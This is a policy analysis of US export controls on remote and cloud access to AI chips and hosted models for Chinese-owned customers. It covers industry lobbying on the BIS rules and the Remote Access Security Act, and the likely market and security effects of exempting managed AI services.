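The 2024 proposal would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service to verify who their foreign customers were, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2024), providers would also have had to reveal foreign customers' names and IP addresses. Friedman writes in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that BIS received nearly 500 comments.

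The proposal defined an infrastructure product as one that supplies processing, storage or other basic computing resources and leaves the customer "able to deploy and use software that is not predefined". BSA (2024) read this definition as already excluding platform as a service (PaaS), which gives customers a provider's tools for building and running programs, and software as a service (SaaS), which gives them finished applications. BSA supported both exclusions but wanted the final rule to state them explicitly.

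It therefore drafted a sentence to add to the definition, stating that neither platform services nor software services are infrastructure products. The sentence describes platform services as ones that customers use mainly for the provider's own tools and applications, and that usually come with computing resources the provider runs. It describes software services as "allowing users to connect to and use cloud-based applications over the internet".

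A business chatbot easily fits the description of software services. A programming interface to a hosted model could count as an application or a set of tools, but BSA's sentence would exclude it either way. The addition goes furthest with managed training. The customer brings its own training code, which is hardly "predefined", so the proposal's test would probably have covered the service. Under BSA's sentence, a provider could argue that the service was excluded because customers come mainly for its training tools and the provider manages the chips. BSA also listed "serverless" services as excluded, although many of these run code that the customer wrote, on machines that the provider starts and stops. BSA presented the sentence as a clarification, but it could have exempted services that give customers a good deal of control.

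BSA's membership helps to explain the breadth of the exclusion it sought. Its members in 2024 included Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, which rent out computing power, but also Adobe, Salesforce, Zoom and many others that mainly sell software. For most members, whether the rule applied to them at all would have depended on the exclusion.

For the companies that remained covered, BSA proposed limiting the AI reports to foreign customers with access to a very large amount of training computation, such as 10²⁶ operations, and making those customers file any reports themselves. It also suggested exempting some lower-risk foreign governments. Commerce's proposal already offered an exemption from the identification duties to providers with a programme for deterring abuse. BSA wanted providers to qualify by meeting published standards, without a formal application. The US-China Business Council also favoured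 such programmes, but complained that Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose nearly 400 members include cloud providers, focused on AI training. SIIA (2024) pointed out that the proposal defined training as any process in which a model learns from data, with no minimum size, and asked BIS to state that fine-tuning was not covered. It also objected to reports on any use of a service that "could result" in a powerful model, since almost any purchase of computing might eventually do so. It wanted reporting limited to use that actually produced such a model.

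Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, submitted its own comment. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reports that AWS asked Commerce to clarify the proposal and warned that it would drive customers to foreign providers, which would detract from the proposal's security objectives.

Commerce has not made the proposal final, so it has neither accepted nor rejected BSA's sentence. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders, the one behind the AI reports. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was to renew Microsoft's call on 8 December 2026 for the government to require cloud companies to screen customers that develop AI software on their infrastructure and to report questionable behaviour. As described,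 that duty would apply mainly to compute rental and managed training, and much less to the sale of answers from a finished model.

### Requests about the Remote Access Security Act

Early in 2025 the large providers were more concerned with the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip shipments to many countries. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft urges Trump administration to relax chip export curbs* (2025) reports that Smith and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, criticised it within hours of each other. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS decided not to enforce the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The companies got what they wanted, but the dispute was about where they could build data centres rather than which services they could sell from them.

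That September, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents 80 technology companies, warned congressional leaders in a letter that the Remote Access Security Act could harm American competitiveness (ITI, 2025). It asked Congress to at least narrow the bill to areas of concern such as computing power, quantum information science and malicious cyber activity. ITI saw "some improvements" in a version by Senators McCormick and Wyden but wanted more specific limits. It did not propose wording or ask Congress to exempt managed services.

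The House and Senate texts now differ on that point. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* gives both software and infrastructure services as examples of what the House bill would let BIS regulate. The House passed the bill under suspension of the rules, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). That procedure bars floor amendments, so no member could offer an exemption there.

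The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which McCormick, Wyden and two colleagues introduced, applies only to access through a "cloud infrastructure service". The bill bases that term on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition of infrastructure as a service. That definition excludes hosted inference, and most likely also excludes fine-tuning and much of managed training. The bill also covers only items on the Commerce Control List, requires a finding of serious risk, and ends the new authority after ten years.

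The Senate's definition is close to what BSA sought in 2024, but no public document appears to show that a company or association supplied it. The definition also would not exempt anyone from § 744.24, which does not depend on the bill.

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate definition is too narrow, because a company that BIS stopped from renting bare servers could train the same model on a managed platform. The think tank proposes adding platform services, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. "Operate" would cover a private endpoint, but it would cover hosted inference only if the customer, rather than the provider, is operating the model.

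Oracle, which rents out chips on a large scale, has made the most detailed public case against the Senate bill. In *How we win*, Oracle executive vice president Glueck (2026) calls the bill "overbroad" and complains that it doesn't mention chips, computing capacity or language models. Glueck accepts restrictions on adversaries' militaries, intelligence services, sanctioned entities and diversion networks, but no others. The article overstates the bill's reach by describing it as a ban on all cloud services to all Chinese customers. The text introduced in December 2025 lets BIS impose controls, and only on infrastructure services. However, its definition of a foreign person of concern is wide and includes anyone subject to the jurisdiction of the Chinese government.

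### What is public about the November rule

BIS invited no comments before it issued the remote access rule, so there is no public file of what companies asked for while officials were writing it. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in August 2026 that officials were working on the rule, so companies had time to make their views known. But no cloud company appears to have published wording that would exempt managed AI services from § 744.24.

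Lobbying disclosures add little because federal law requires companies to list the issues they lobbied on and what they spent, but not the position they took. Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in July, lists "Policy issues in cloud computing" and "U.S.-China Trade Relations" but does not mention the Remote Access Security Act. Some other companies' reports list the bill by number, but this shows only that someone raised it with officials or Congress, perhaps to support it.

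The first public requests should appear in docket BIS-2026-0628, which is open until 19 January 2027. They may come late, since in 2024 BSA filed four days before the deadline and SIIA on the last day. Until they do, the view that providers want managed services exempted from § 744.24 rests on their earlier positions and commercial interests. An official who hears the request in a meeting would do well to ask which company is making it and to get the proposed text in writing, because BSA's sentence and Microsoft's list of restricted entities would produce very different rules.

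### How far each request would go

The table sorts the earlier requests into a few kinds and shows how each would apply to the American provider in Johor that sells a hosted model to Chinese-owned companies, if BIS had adopted it for § 744.24.

| Kind of request | Who made it | Effect on the provider in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion of a type of service | BSA, for platforms and software; SIIA, for fine-tuning | BSA's version frees the hosted model at any volume; SIIA's frees only fine-tuning |
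| Exclusion below a volume | BSA, for reports on AI training | Depends on how BIS counts shared chips |
| Restrictions on specific customers only | Microsoft; National Foreign Trade Council; Oracle | Frees hosted models and compute rental alike, except for restricted customers |
| Exemption for providers with approved safeguards | BSA; US-China Business Council | Depends on the provider's own procedures |
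| Delay | BSA and SIIA, for the AI part of the 2024 proposal | The provider still needs a licence, but later |

BSA's figure of 10²⁶ operations was far looser than the threshold BIS later chose. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 758 H200s would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. To finish in 90 days, a customer would need about 32,500 of them. A limit on operations would also suit hosted inference better than a limit on TPP, because a provider can estimate the operations used for each reply and total them by customer.

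The requests for delay were indirect. BSA and SIIA asked Commerce to separate the AI reports from the older rules on cyberattacks, and SIIA wanted more consultation before anyone drafted the AI part. The China Semiconductor Industry Association made a related request in its comments on the October 2023 controls, asking BIS to let American companies honour contracts signed before the new rules came out.

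### The reasons they gave

BSA wanted platforms and software excluded mainly because it considered them low-risk. It argued that malicious users can do little with predefined software, and that reports from providers of such services would have limited value. It added that an explicit exclusion would give companies certainty.

Nearly every submission mentions competition. BSA worried about European and Asian rivals that would face no such duties, and ITI and Oracle about China. Glueck estimates that the Senate bill would shut American infrastructure out of 30 to 45% of the global market.

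Several commenters thought broad controls would defeat their own purpose. BSA said in its reply to the 2023 request that the controls would speed up China's development of its own chips. SIIA expected malicious users to hide behind false identities or move to foreign providers with less experience detecting them and less contact with the US government. It also warned that irrelevant reports could overwhelm BIS.

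Other reasons concerned what providers can know and lawfully disclose. SIIA said that infrastructure providers normally see only how much computing a customer uses and on what type of equipment, not what model the customer is training. Both associations argued that the reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of customer records without legal process. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), two members of Congress have since proposed the Cloud Security Act, a partial remedy that would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce.

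SIIA estimated that identifying customers would cost $2.5 billion a year. It applied the share of revenue that American banks spent on such checks in 2019, about 5.2%, to the infrastructure industry's revenue of $48.6 billion.

### Where the companies' interests diverge

An exemption for managed services would most benefit companies that sell hosted models to Chinese-owned customers from data centres abroad. Microsoft and Amazon sell hosted models but also rent out chips, so it would protect only part of their business. They may also disagree about conditions. Microsoft has asked for mandatory screening since its comments on the 2023 request, while AWS criticised the version that Commerce proposed. A vetting condition could favour the largest sellers, because they can spread the cost of a screening department over more customers than a small company hosting open models can.

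Companies that only rent out chips would gain little from an exemption for managed services, because their Chinese customers want to run their own software. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in which a Japanese cloud provider gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200s. At about 36,000 TPP each, those chips total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold in § 744.24, so a modest increase in the threshold would not help such a provider either. Restrictions limited to specific end users might help, which fits Oracle's position. A company that rents chips to the seller of a hosted model would benefit if the seller's service were exempt, but would have to rely on the seller to keep the service within the exemption's terms.

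Chipmakers can sell both to providers that rent out computing power and to those that host models. According to Tan, Nvidia argues that broad access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology. That argument applies at least as well to rental as to hosted models. An exemption for managed services alone would preserve some demand for inference chips but leave the large training contracts restricted. Intel's and AMD's reported comments on the October 2023 rules were about a separate issue, the paperwork for exporting chips just below the limits.

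AI laboratories that refuse Chinese customers have the least to gain in sales from an exemption, which would bring them few new customers and could help competitors that do sell to Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies majority-owned by Chinese ones. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says Anthropic's spending is concentrated on export controls and safety standards, while OpenAI's is weighted towards copyright, energy and infrastructure.

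These laboratories still have a stake in how the government treats access to a hosted model. In 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access to the models. IAPS considers it unclear whether the requirement covered customers who used the models remotely and never received the weights. A general rule that remote use of a model is not an export might have prevented the shutdown, but an exemption from § 744.24 alone would not have, because the letter was based on separate controls on military and intelligence uses.

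## Testing the claim that Chinese clouds would take the market

The main commercial argument for an exemption is that Chinese-owned customers will buy from Chinese clouds if American ones turn them away. Gear Live, a technology site, summarizes this argument by critics as "You cannot delete demand for compute, you can only relocate it." Suppose the provider in Johor decides that § 744.24 covers its chat model and stops serving its larger Chinese-owned customers. Those customers could quickly switch to Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei, which all sell cloud AI services. The American provider would lose the revenue, and the customers would still have a capable model.

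Providers can also argue that the revenue they lose would help China catch up. A reader of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, made this argument about chips in 2025. The reader expected inference to account for more than 90% of demand for AI computing, and argued that Chinese chipmakers that won the inference market could use the revenue to design better training chips. The same reasoning applies to services, because a Chinese cloud with more customers buys more Chinese chips.

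The argument also applies to non-Chinese customers. According to Gear Live, the researcher Charles Mok argued in The Diplomat in July 2026 that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in third countries towards Chinese technology. American officials have worried about this too. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), one aim of the AI Diffusion Rule was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative.

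The full claim holds only if Chinese-owned customers now buy a meaningful amount of US-hosted AI and would switch to Chinese clouds if they lost it, rather than do without. Chinese clouds would also need the models and chips to serve them, the added revenue would have to speed up Chinese AI, and customers in third countries would have to switch too. Whether these conditions hold depends partly on which customers the claim covers.

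| Customer | Does its use count under § 744.24? | Other obstacles to buying US-hosted AI | Likely alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Yes | Chinese rules on licences, content and data; refusal by OpenAI and Anthropic | Chinese clouds |
| Chinese-owned company abroad | Yes | Refusal by Anthropic | Other American models, Chinese clouds |
| Non-Chinese company in Southeast Asia | No | Few | It can keep its American provider |

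### How much US-hosted AI Chinese customers buy

The large American cloud companies do not publish their sales of hosted AI to Chinese customers. The closest figure from Microsoft is China's share of its total revenue, which Brad Smith told a House committee in June 2024 was about 1.4 or 1.5%. Microsoft's revenue that year was $245 billion, so 1.5% is about $3.7 billion, including Windows, Office and everything else it sells there.

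Anthropic gave a more direct figure when it barred majority-Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. One of its executives told the Financial Times that the change would cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's annualised revenue was then a little over $5 billion, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6%, a large share for a company that did not officially sell in China.

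Serving that demand would not take many chips. If customers paid an average of $2 per million tokens, counting input and output together (an assumption, since model prices vary widely), $300 million would buy 150 trillion tokens a year, or about 411 billion a day. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's service in February 2025, serving 411 billion tokens a day would take about 960 H800s, about a quarter more than the 758 chips at which § 744.24 begins to apply. A larger model would need several times as many chips.

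Anthropic's figure is more than a year old, and demand has grown quickly since. Alibaba's revenue from AI-related products has at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. Chinese-owned customers might now spend several billion dollars a year on American models if every provider accepted them, but no published data confirm this.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure, counting $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of its work. Most of this is probably compute rental, given the size of contracts such as Tencent's for B200s, so providers should not cite the total to support exempting managed services.

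Some customers would not have to leave even if § 744.24 covered hosted inference. The provider in Johor could serve them from a separate pool below the threshold, or send their requests to Virginia, where the section apparently does not apply. Sending requests to Virginia would add perhaps a fifth of a second to a reply that may take 20 seconds to write, so few users would notice. But it would also use scarce capacity in the United States, and some customers need their data to stay in Asia. Congress could also block this option by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

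The claim that Chinese customers buy a meaningful amount is therefore plausible but unproven. Providers have the missing figures. A useful submission to BIS would separate hosted inference from rental, split the revenue among the three kinds of customer in the table, and state how much of it comes from demand the provider could not serve from the United States or below the threshold.

### What Chinese rules already close

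China restricts foreign cloud and AI services through several sets of rules. Running a data centre or an online information service there requires a value-added telecoms licence. For years, foreign investors could own no more than half of a licensed company. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services in mainland China through Chinese companies that operate the data centres.

China has begun to relax its limit on foreign ownership. *China courts foreign firms with telecoms opening as US tightens curbs* (Jiang, 2026) reports that wholly foreign-owned companies may now operate in pilot zones, including Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. The government had approved 166 foreign companies since February 2025. Yang Guang, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, expected little effect on the domestic market, because competition is already fierce and the change is limited to the zones.

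A company with a telecoms licence still faces restrictions on the models it can offer. Since August 2023, anyone who provides generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to follow rules on content, and services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the government. Regulators can have foreign services blocked if they break these rules. An American company offering a chatbot to Chinese consumers would have to censor it to comply, and would have to defend doing so in the United States.

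The 2023 rules do not cover a company that uses a model without offering it to the public, so a Shanghai insurer could in principle use an American model to summarise claimants' letters for its own staff. But Chinese law treats health information as sensitive, and a company that sends sensitive data on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year generally needs to pass a government security assessment first. An insurer that handles thousands of medical claims would find it much simpler to use a model hosted in China.

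Most of the market inside China is thus closed to American hosted models for reasons unrelated to § 744.24, so an exemption could not open it. The rest is mainly internal business use involving little sensitive data, such as programming, and use by the Chinese offices of multinational companies that use the same model worldwide.

The Chinese government also favours domestic suppliers when Washington loosens its controls. In July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, Chinese regulators summoned the company over possible "backdoor safety risks" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. According to Tan, Beijing has pressed technology companies to adopt Chinese chips and shown little enthusiasm for the offer of H200s. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, notes that Anthropic warns investors of an equivalent risk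 for models in its share prospectus: China may restrict access to American ones in response to US measures.

This weakens the providers' argument, because an American exemption cannot preserve business that Beijing intends to move to Chinese suppliers. But the quality of American products does keep some customers from switching. Alibaba and ByteDance rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their best models while officials were urging them to buy Chinese ones.

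### What customers did when OpenAI and Anthropic refused them

Two American laboratories have already turned Chinese customers away, which offers some evidence of how the market would react. OpenAI never officially offered its models in China, but many developers there used its API. In June 2024 it told them it would block their traffic from 9 July. Within days Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese AI company Zhipu were offering free usage and help moving programs to their models. Switching was fairly easy, because a program that sends text to one hosted model usually needs only small changes to send it to another.

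Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), an AFP news agency report, says that the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. It is hard to know how much of that growth to attribute to OpenAI's decision, because Chinese rules kept foreign chatbots out of the consumer market anyway and Chinese models were improving quickly. Microsoft also continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible customers in China from data centres elsewhere, so some business customers did not have to switch.

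Anthropic's decision is closer to § 744.24 because it was based on ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* covers companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places such as China, "regardless of where they operate". The policy therefore included Chinese-owned companies in Singapore or London, which could lawfully use any American model whose provider would accept them.

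Zhipu again advertised a package for switching to its models, this time to users of Anthropic's Claude. ByteDance instead kept offering American models in Trae, a programming tool that it sells outside China. After Trae lost access to Claude in November 2025, its users could still switch to models from OpenAI and Google.

Other customers tried to keep their access. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said that some groups were already reaching its services through subsidiaries in other countries. According to Zhou, the company said in its October 2026 prospectus that third parties have got round its controls. Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026) reports that the company has also recently blocked people who travel to China or Hong Kong from using its products there. People who go to the trouble of getting round such controls presumably do not regard a Chinese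 model as an equal substitute.

Losing these customers did not visibly harm Anthropic's business. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* (2026) reported rapid sales growth 13 months after the ban. But this growth is little evidence of where the customers went, and the loss would have hurt a slower-growing company more.

The two withdrawals support the claim that customers find another supplier instead of going without. They are weaker evidence that the supplier will be Chinese, because other American sellers remained in both cases. Section 744.24 applies to all American sellers, so if it covered hosted inference, a company like ByteDance would have fewer American models to fall back on. Chinese suppliers would then probably gain a larger share of switching customers than they did in 2025, especially among large customers whose use approaches the threshold.

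### Whether Chinese clouds have the models and chips

For most business tasks, Chinese models are good enough. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores in December that the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best American models on public sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A three-month lag will hardly affect an insurer that wants letters summarised, but it may affect the daily work of a software company whose programmers rely on the best available coding model.

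Chips are a harder problem for Chinese clouds, though more for training than for inference. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports what both companies told investors in the week the rule came out. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, expected no impact on the cloud business because it mainly runs inference, which now needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese-made chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said training the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer.

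The difference makes technical sense because a training run spreads one job over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slow connections or unreliable software hold up all of them. A reply from a finished model needs only a small group of chips, and a cloud can add more groups as demand grows. Mature software and good networking across large clusters therefore matter most in training, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists both among the advantages of Nvidia's H200 over Huawei's Ascend chips.

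Tencent had reason to reassure its investors, but DeepSeek has reported similar progress. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also published the code it uses, which should help other companies serve models on Huawei's hardware.

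Chinese AI chips are still in short supply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in Huawei's production, and inference depends heavily on that memory. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* calls China's chip output "meager" and says that even this depends on foreign manufacturing tools. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

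Chinese clouds must also replace the chips they can no longer rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). If Chinese companies lost all of that, they would need 50% more capacity at home to make up for it.

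Alibaba's forecast reflects the shortage. Its cloud revenue grew by 53% in the quarter from July to September 2026, but chief executive Eddie Wu said the new rule and uncertainty over supplies could slow growth to between 30% and 45% before it returned to 50% or more by 2028. If Alibaba had expected the rule to bring it many customers from American clouds, it would have had reason to forecast faster growth. But the forecast combines all the rule's effects, including the loss of rented chips, so it cannot show how many customers of hosted models would move.

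Alibaba expects the shortage to ease. Its new chip, the Zhenwu V900, is due to enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (Cheng, 2026). Wu predicted that output from T-Head, Alibaba's chip design division, would increase substantially in 2027 or 2028. An estimate of market loss that is too high for 2026 could therefore be about right for 2028, which is one reason for BIS to revisit any decision it makes now.

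For now, Chinese clouds can provide ordinary hosted inference at home. They can obtain the 960 chips in the earlier estimate, or twice as many if Huawei's chips each do half as much work. They have much less capacity to spare for large customers abroad.

### What the added revenue would do for Chinese AI

The displaced revenue would make little difference to Alibaba. If every customer that Anthropic turned away in 2025 had gone to Alibaba and spent the same $300 million a year, Alibaba would have gained about 500 million yuan a quarter. According to Cheng, Alibaba's revenue from AI-related products was 17.9 billion yuan between July and September 2026, so the gain would have been about 3%. The actual gain would have been smaller, because Chinese models cost much less and several companies would have shared the customers.

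Revenue also overstates what Alibaba could invest. Its cloud business made an operating profit of 14.5% of revenue by its own adjusted measure, so 500 million yuan in sales would yield about 73 million yuan in profit. Alibaba's capital spending that quarter was 50.5 billion yuan. Even if Chinese-owned customers had ten times as much business to move, the profit would pay for less than 2% of that spending.

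Alibaba also does not wait for revenue before it invests. *阿里最新财报* (Chen, 2026) reports that it spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it took in during the quarter, mainly on cloud infrastructure. Tencent's capital spending rose more than sixfold to 81.4 billion yuan, which exceeded its net profit of 65.1 billion. According to MarketBeat's (2025) summary of an earnings call a year earlier, Alibaba told investors that its plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three years might be too low and that supply was constrained. Companies in this position need more chips, and gaining a few more customers would not provide them.

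The rule also costs Alibaba revenue. If growth falls from 53% to between 30% and 45%, its cloud business will take in roughly 20 to 56 billion yuan less over the next year than if the pace had held. The $300 million from Anthropic's former customers comes to about 2 billion yuan.

Providers can argue more convincingly that Chinese companies would learn from serving more customers. Software is one of the areas where Nvidia leads, and each business that runs its work on Ascend chips finds faults in Huawei's software and gives engineers a reason to fix them. Lau predicted that the US controls would "speed up" the development of China's chip industry because all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips. That effect comes mostly from the controls on chips and compute rental. Chinese clouds already run enormous amounts of inference for domestic customers, so they would learn only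 a limited amount from also serving customers who now use American models.

Present evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that lost sales of hosted AI would noticeably speed up Chinese AI. The claim would be stronger if Chinese providers were short of customers rather than chips, which may happen once Chinese chip production catches up.

### Customers outside China

Chinese-owned companies abroad are the most likely to move to Chinese clouds. Many already have a Chinese supplier at home, and the data rules that keep customers inside China away from American models often do not affect their foreign operations. American providers can therefore compete for their business today and could lose it under § 744.24. In *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026), researcher Chen Jing says that Chinese clouds abroad used to serve mainly Chinese businesses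 and now also compete for local ones.

Ma, who writes for the state-run Global Times, describes a rapid expansion. Alibaba plans to open its first data centres in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands and add others in countries including Malaysia and Germany. It plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2032. ByteDance has partnered with a Saudi telecoms company, and Huawei planned to start selling a service for AI computing clusters abroad on 30 November 2026.

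Some of these plans depend on chips that the companies may not get. Alibaba needs a licence to put advanced American chips in its own data centres anywhere, and § 744.24 now limits what it can rent in data centres owned by others. According to Chan, Alibaba has warned that the new rules could affect some of its expansion. Tan describes a severe near-term shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. American clouds might lose their Chinese customers in Malaysia because of the rule, but it also hinders their main Chinese competitors there.

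By contrast, use by a Thai bank with no Chinese parent does not count under § 744.24, so its American provider can serve it with or without an exemption. The rule may still affect the bank, because the provider has to ask all its customers about their ownership to find out which are Chinese-owned. Tan reports concern that the cost of such checks could lead data centres in the region to choose Chinese chips. An exemption would remove this burden only if it did not require the same checks.

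The separate licence requirement for chips sent to Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries probably matters more to the bank. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have put related loans on hold. If local data centres cannot get American chips, they have a reason to consider Chinese ones. The country requirement would cause this, and exempting managed services from § 744.24 would not change it. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate the EAR.

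Many foreign developers already use Chinese models. Ma cites a count of 61.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models in one week of September 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. At DeepSeek's efficiency in early 2025, that volume would require about 20,000 H800s. But usage of Chinese models is a poor measure of how much business Chinese clouds have won, because many of these models have downloadable weights and American companies host them too. A developer in Jakarta who chooses a Chinese model may be paying an American provider.

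Reliability may worry foreign customers more than the treatment of their Chinese competitors. Anthropic's shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 also affected customers with no connection to China. The Commerce Department later lifted its restrictions and the models returned, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that something similar could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A Thai bank, for example, has good reason to keep a second supplier ready, perhaps a Chinese one, whatever BIS decides about managed services.

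## Testing the security objection

The security objection to an exemption is that a Beijing company barred from owning advanced chips should not get the benefit of them over a network either, because that would undermine the purpose of the chip controls. Members of Congress have often made this argument about rented chips but have said much less about hosted models, whose customers receive a model's answers rather than access to the chips. Officials therefore have to work out how much of the argument applies to hosted models.

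### What lawmakers have argued

Mike Lawler, the New York Republican behind the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, told the House in January 2026 that export controls are "only as strong as the weakest link", according to the Congressional Record. Bill Huizenga of Michigan said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Michael Baumgartner of Washington gave the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre.

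Nobody in the debate named hosted models, though Huizenga's phrase "cloud-based access to our most advanced AI technologies" is broad enough to include them. Baumgartner told members that the bill dealt with "cloud infrastructure" and with users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Senate's version has those limits, but the House text covers any foreign person and any network connection. Members may therefore have approved authority over hosted models after hearing an explanation about rented chips.

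The bill's Senate sponsors also talked about hardware. Sen. Dave McCormick's office used the same example of a rented cluster in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), and Ron Wyden objected that foreign countries could get around export bans "just by accessing servers over the internet". The Senate bill lists one danger that involves using software rather than training it, which is access to "capabilities primarily designed for offensive cyberspace operations". But it covers such access only through an infrastructure service, and a general chat model is not primarily designed for attacks.

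John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, has been the most persistent critic of Chinese cloud access. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the remote access rule and said America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". In June he and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had already announced the Cloud Security Act, numbered H.R. 9546 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026). Gottheimer wanted to stop China from "simply renting what they can't buy", and Moolenaar warned that China was trying to train its models in American data centres.

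The two sponsors described the bill differently. In *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office said it would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Moolenaar said in the same release that it would require providers to verify their users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also reported mandatory checks. Its wording closely matches the title of an earlier Gottheimer draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), so the description of the checks as mandatory probably comes from that draft. The January draft would have made infrastructure providers verify foreign customers and report certain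 ones to the intelligence agencies. Neither sponsor's description of the bill mentions hosted inference.

In August 2026, Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced four bills together. Warner said the United States could not let adversaries "turn our own technologies against us", according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). None of the four would restrict a cloud service:

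- The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require yearly reports on China's AI, including its remote use of computing power, its use of distillation, and the hardware that runs its models.
- The U.S. Senate's *ADVERSARIES Act* (2026) would make BIS review whether American affiliates of companies on the Entity List or Military End User List can obtain items that their parents cannot.
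- Another bill would give the government ten years instead of five to bring export control cases.
- The BIS STRENGTH Act would let the bureau hire up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service.

Under the longer time limit, a provider of hosted models that wrongly decided its service was exempt could still face a case a decade later, and would need records of who its customers were and how it counted their use.

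A few proposals come closer to covering hosted models. Also in August, Wyden, John Cornyn and four other members urged the Commerce Department to finish rules against helping the civilian spy agencies of China, Russia and other adversaries. They complained that without the finished rules, those agencies can still obtain American AI assistance, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers press Commerce to restrict Americans from aiding foreign spy agencies* (2026). An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act, would have let BIS control future AI systems that threaten national security, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Remote Access Security Act, objects to Chinese use of American chips to "train and run AI models", so its argument covers at least inference on rented chips.

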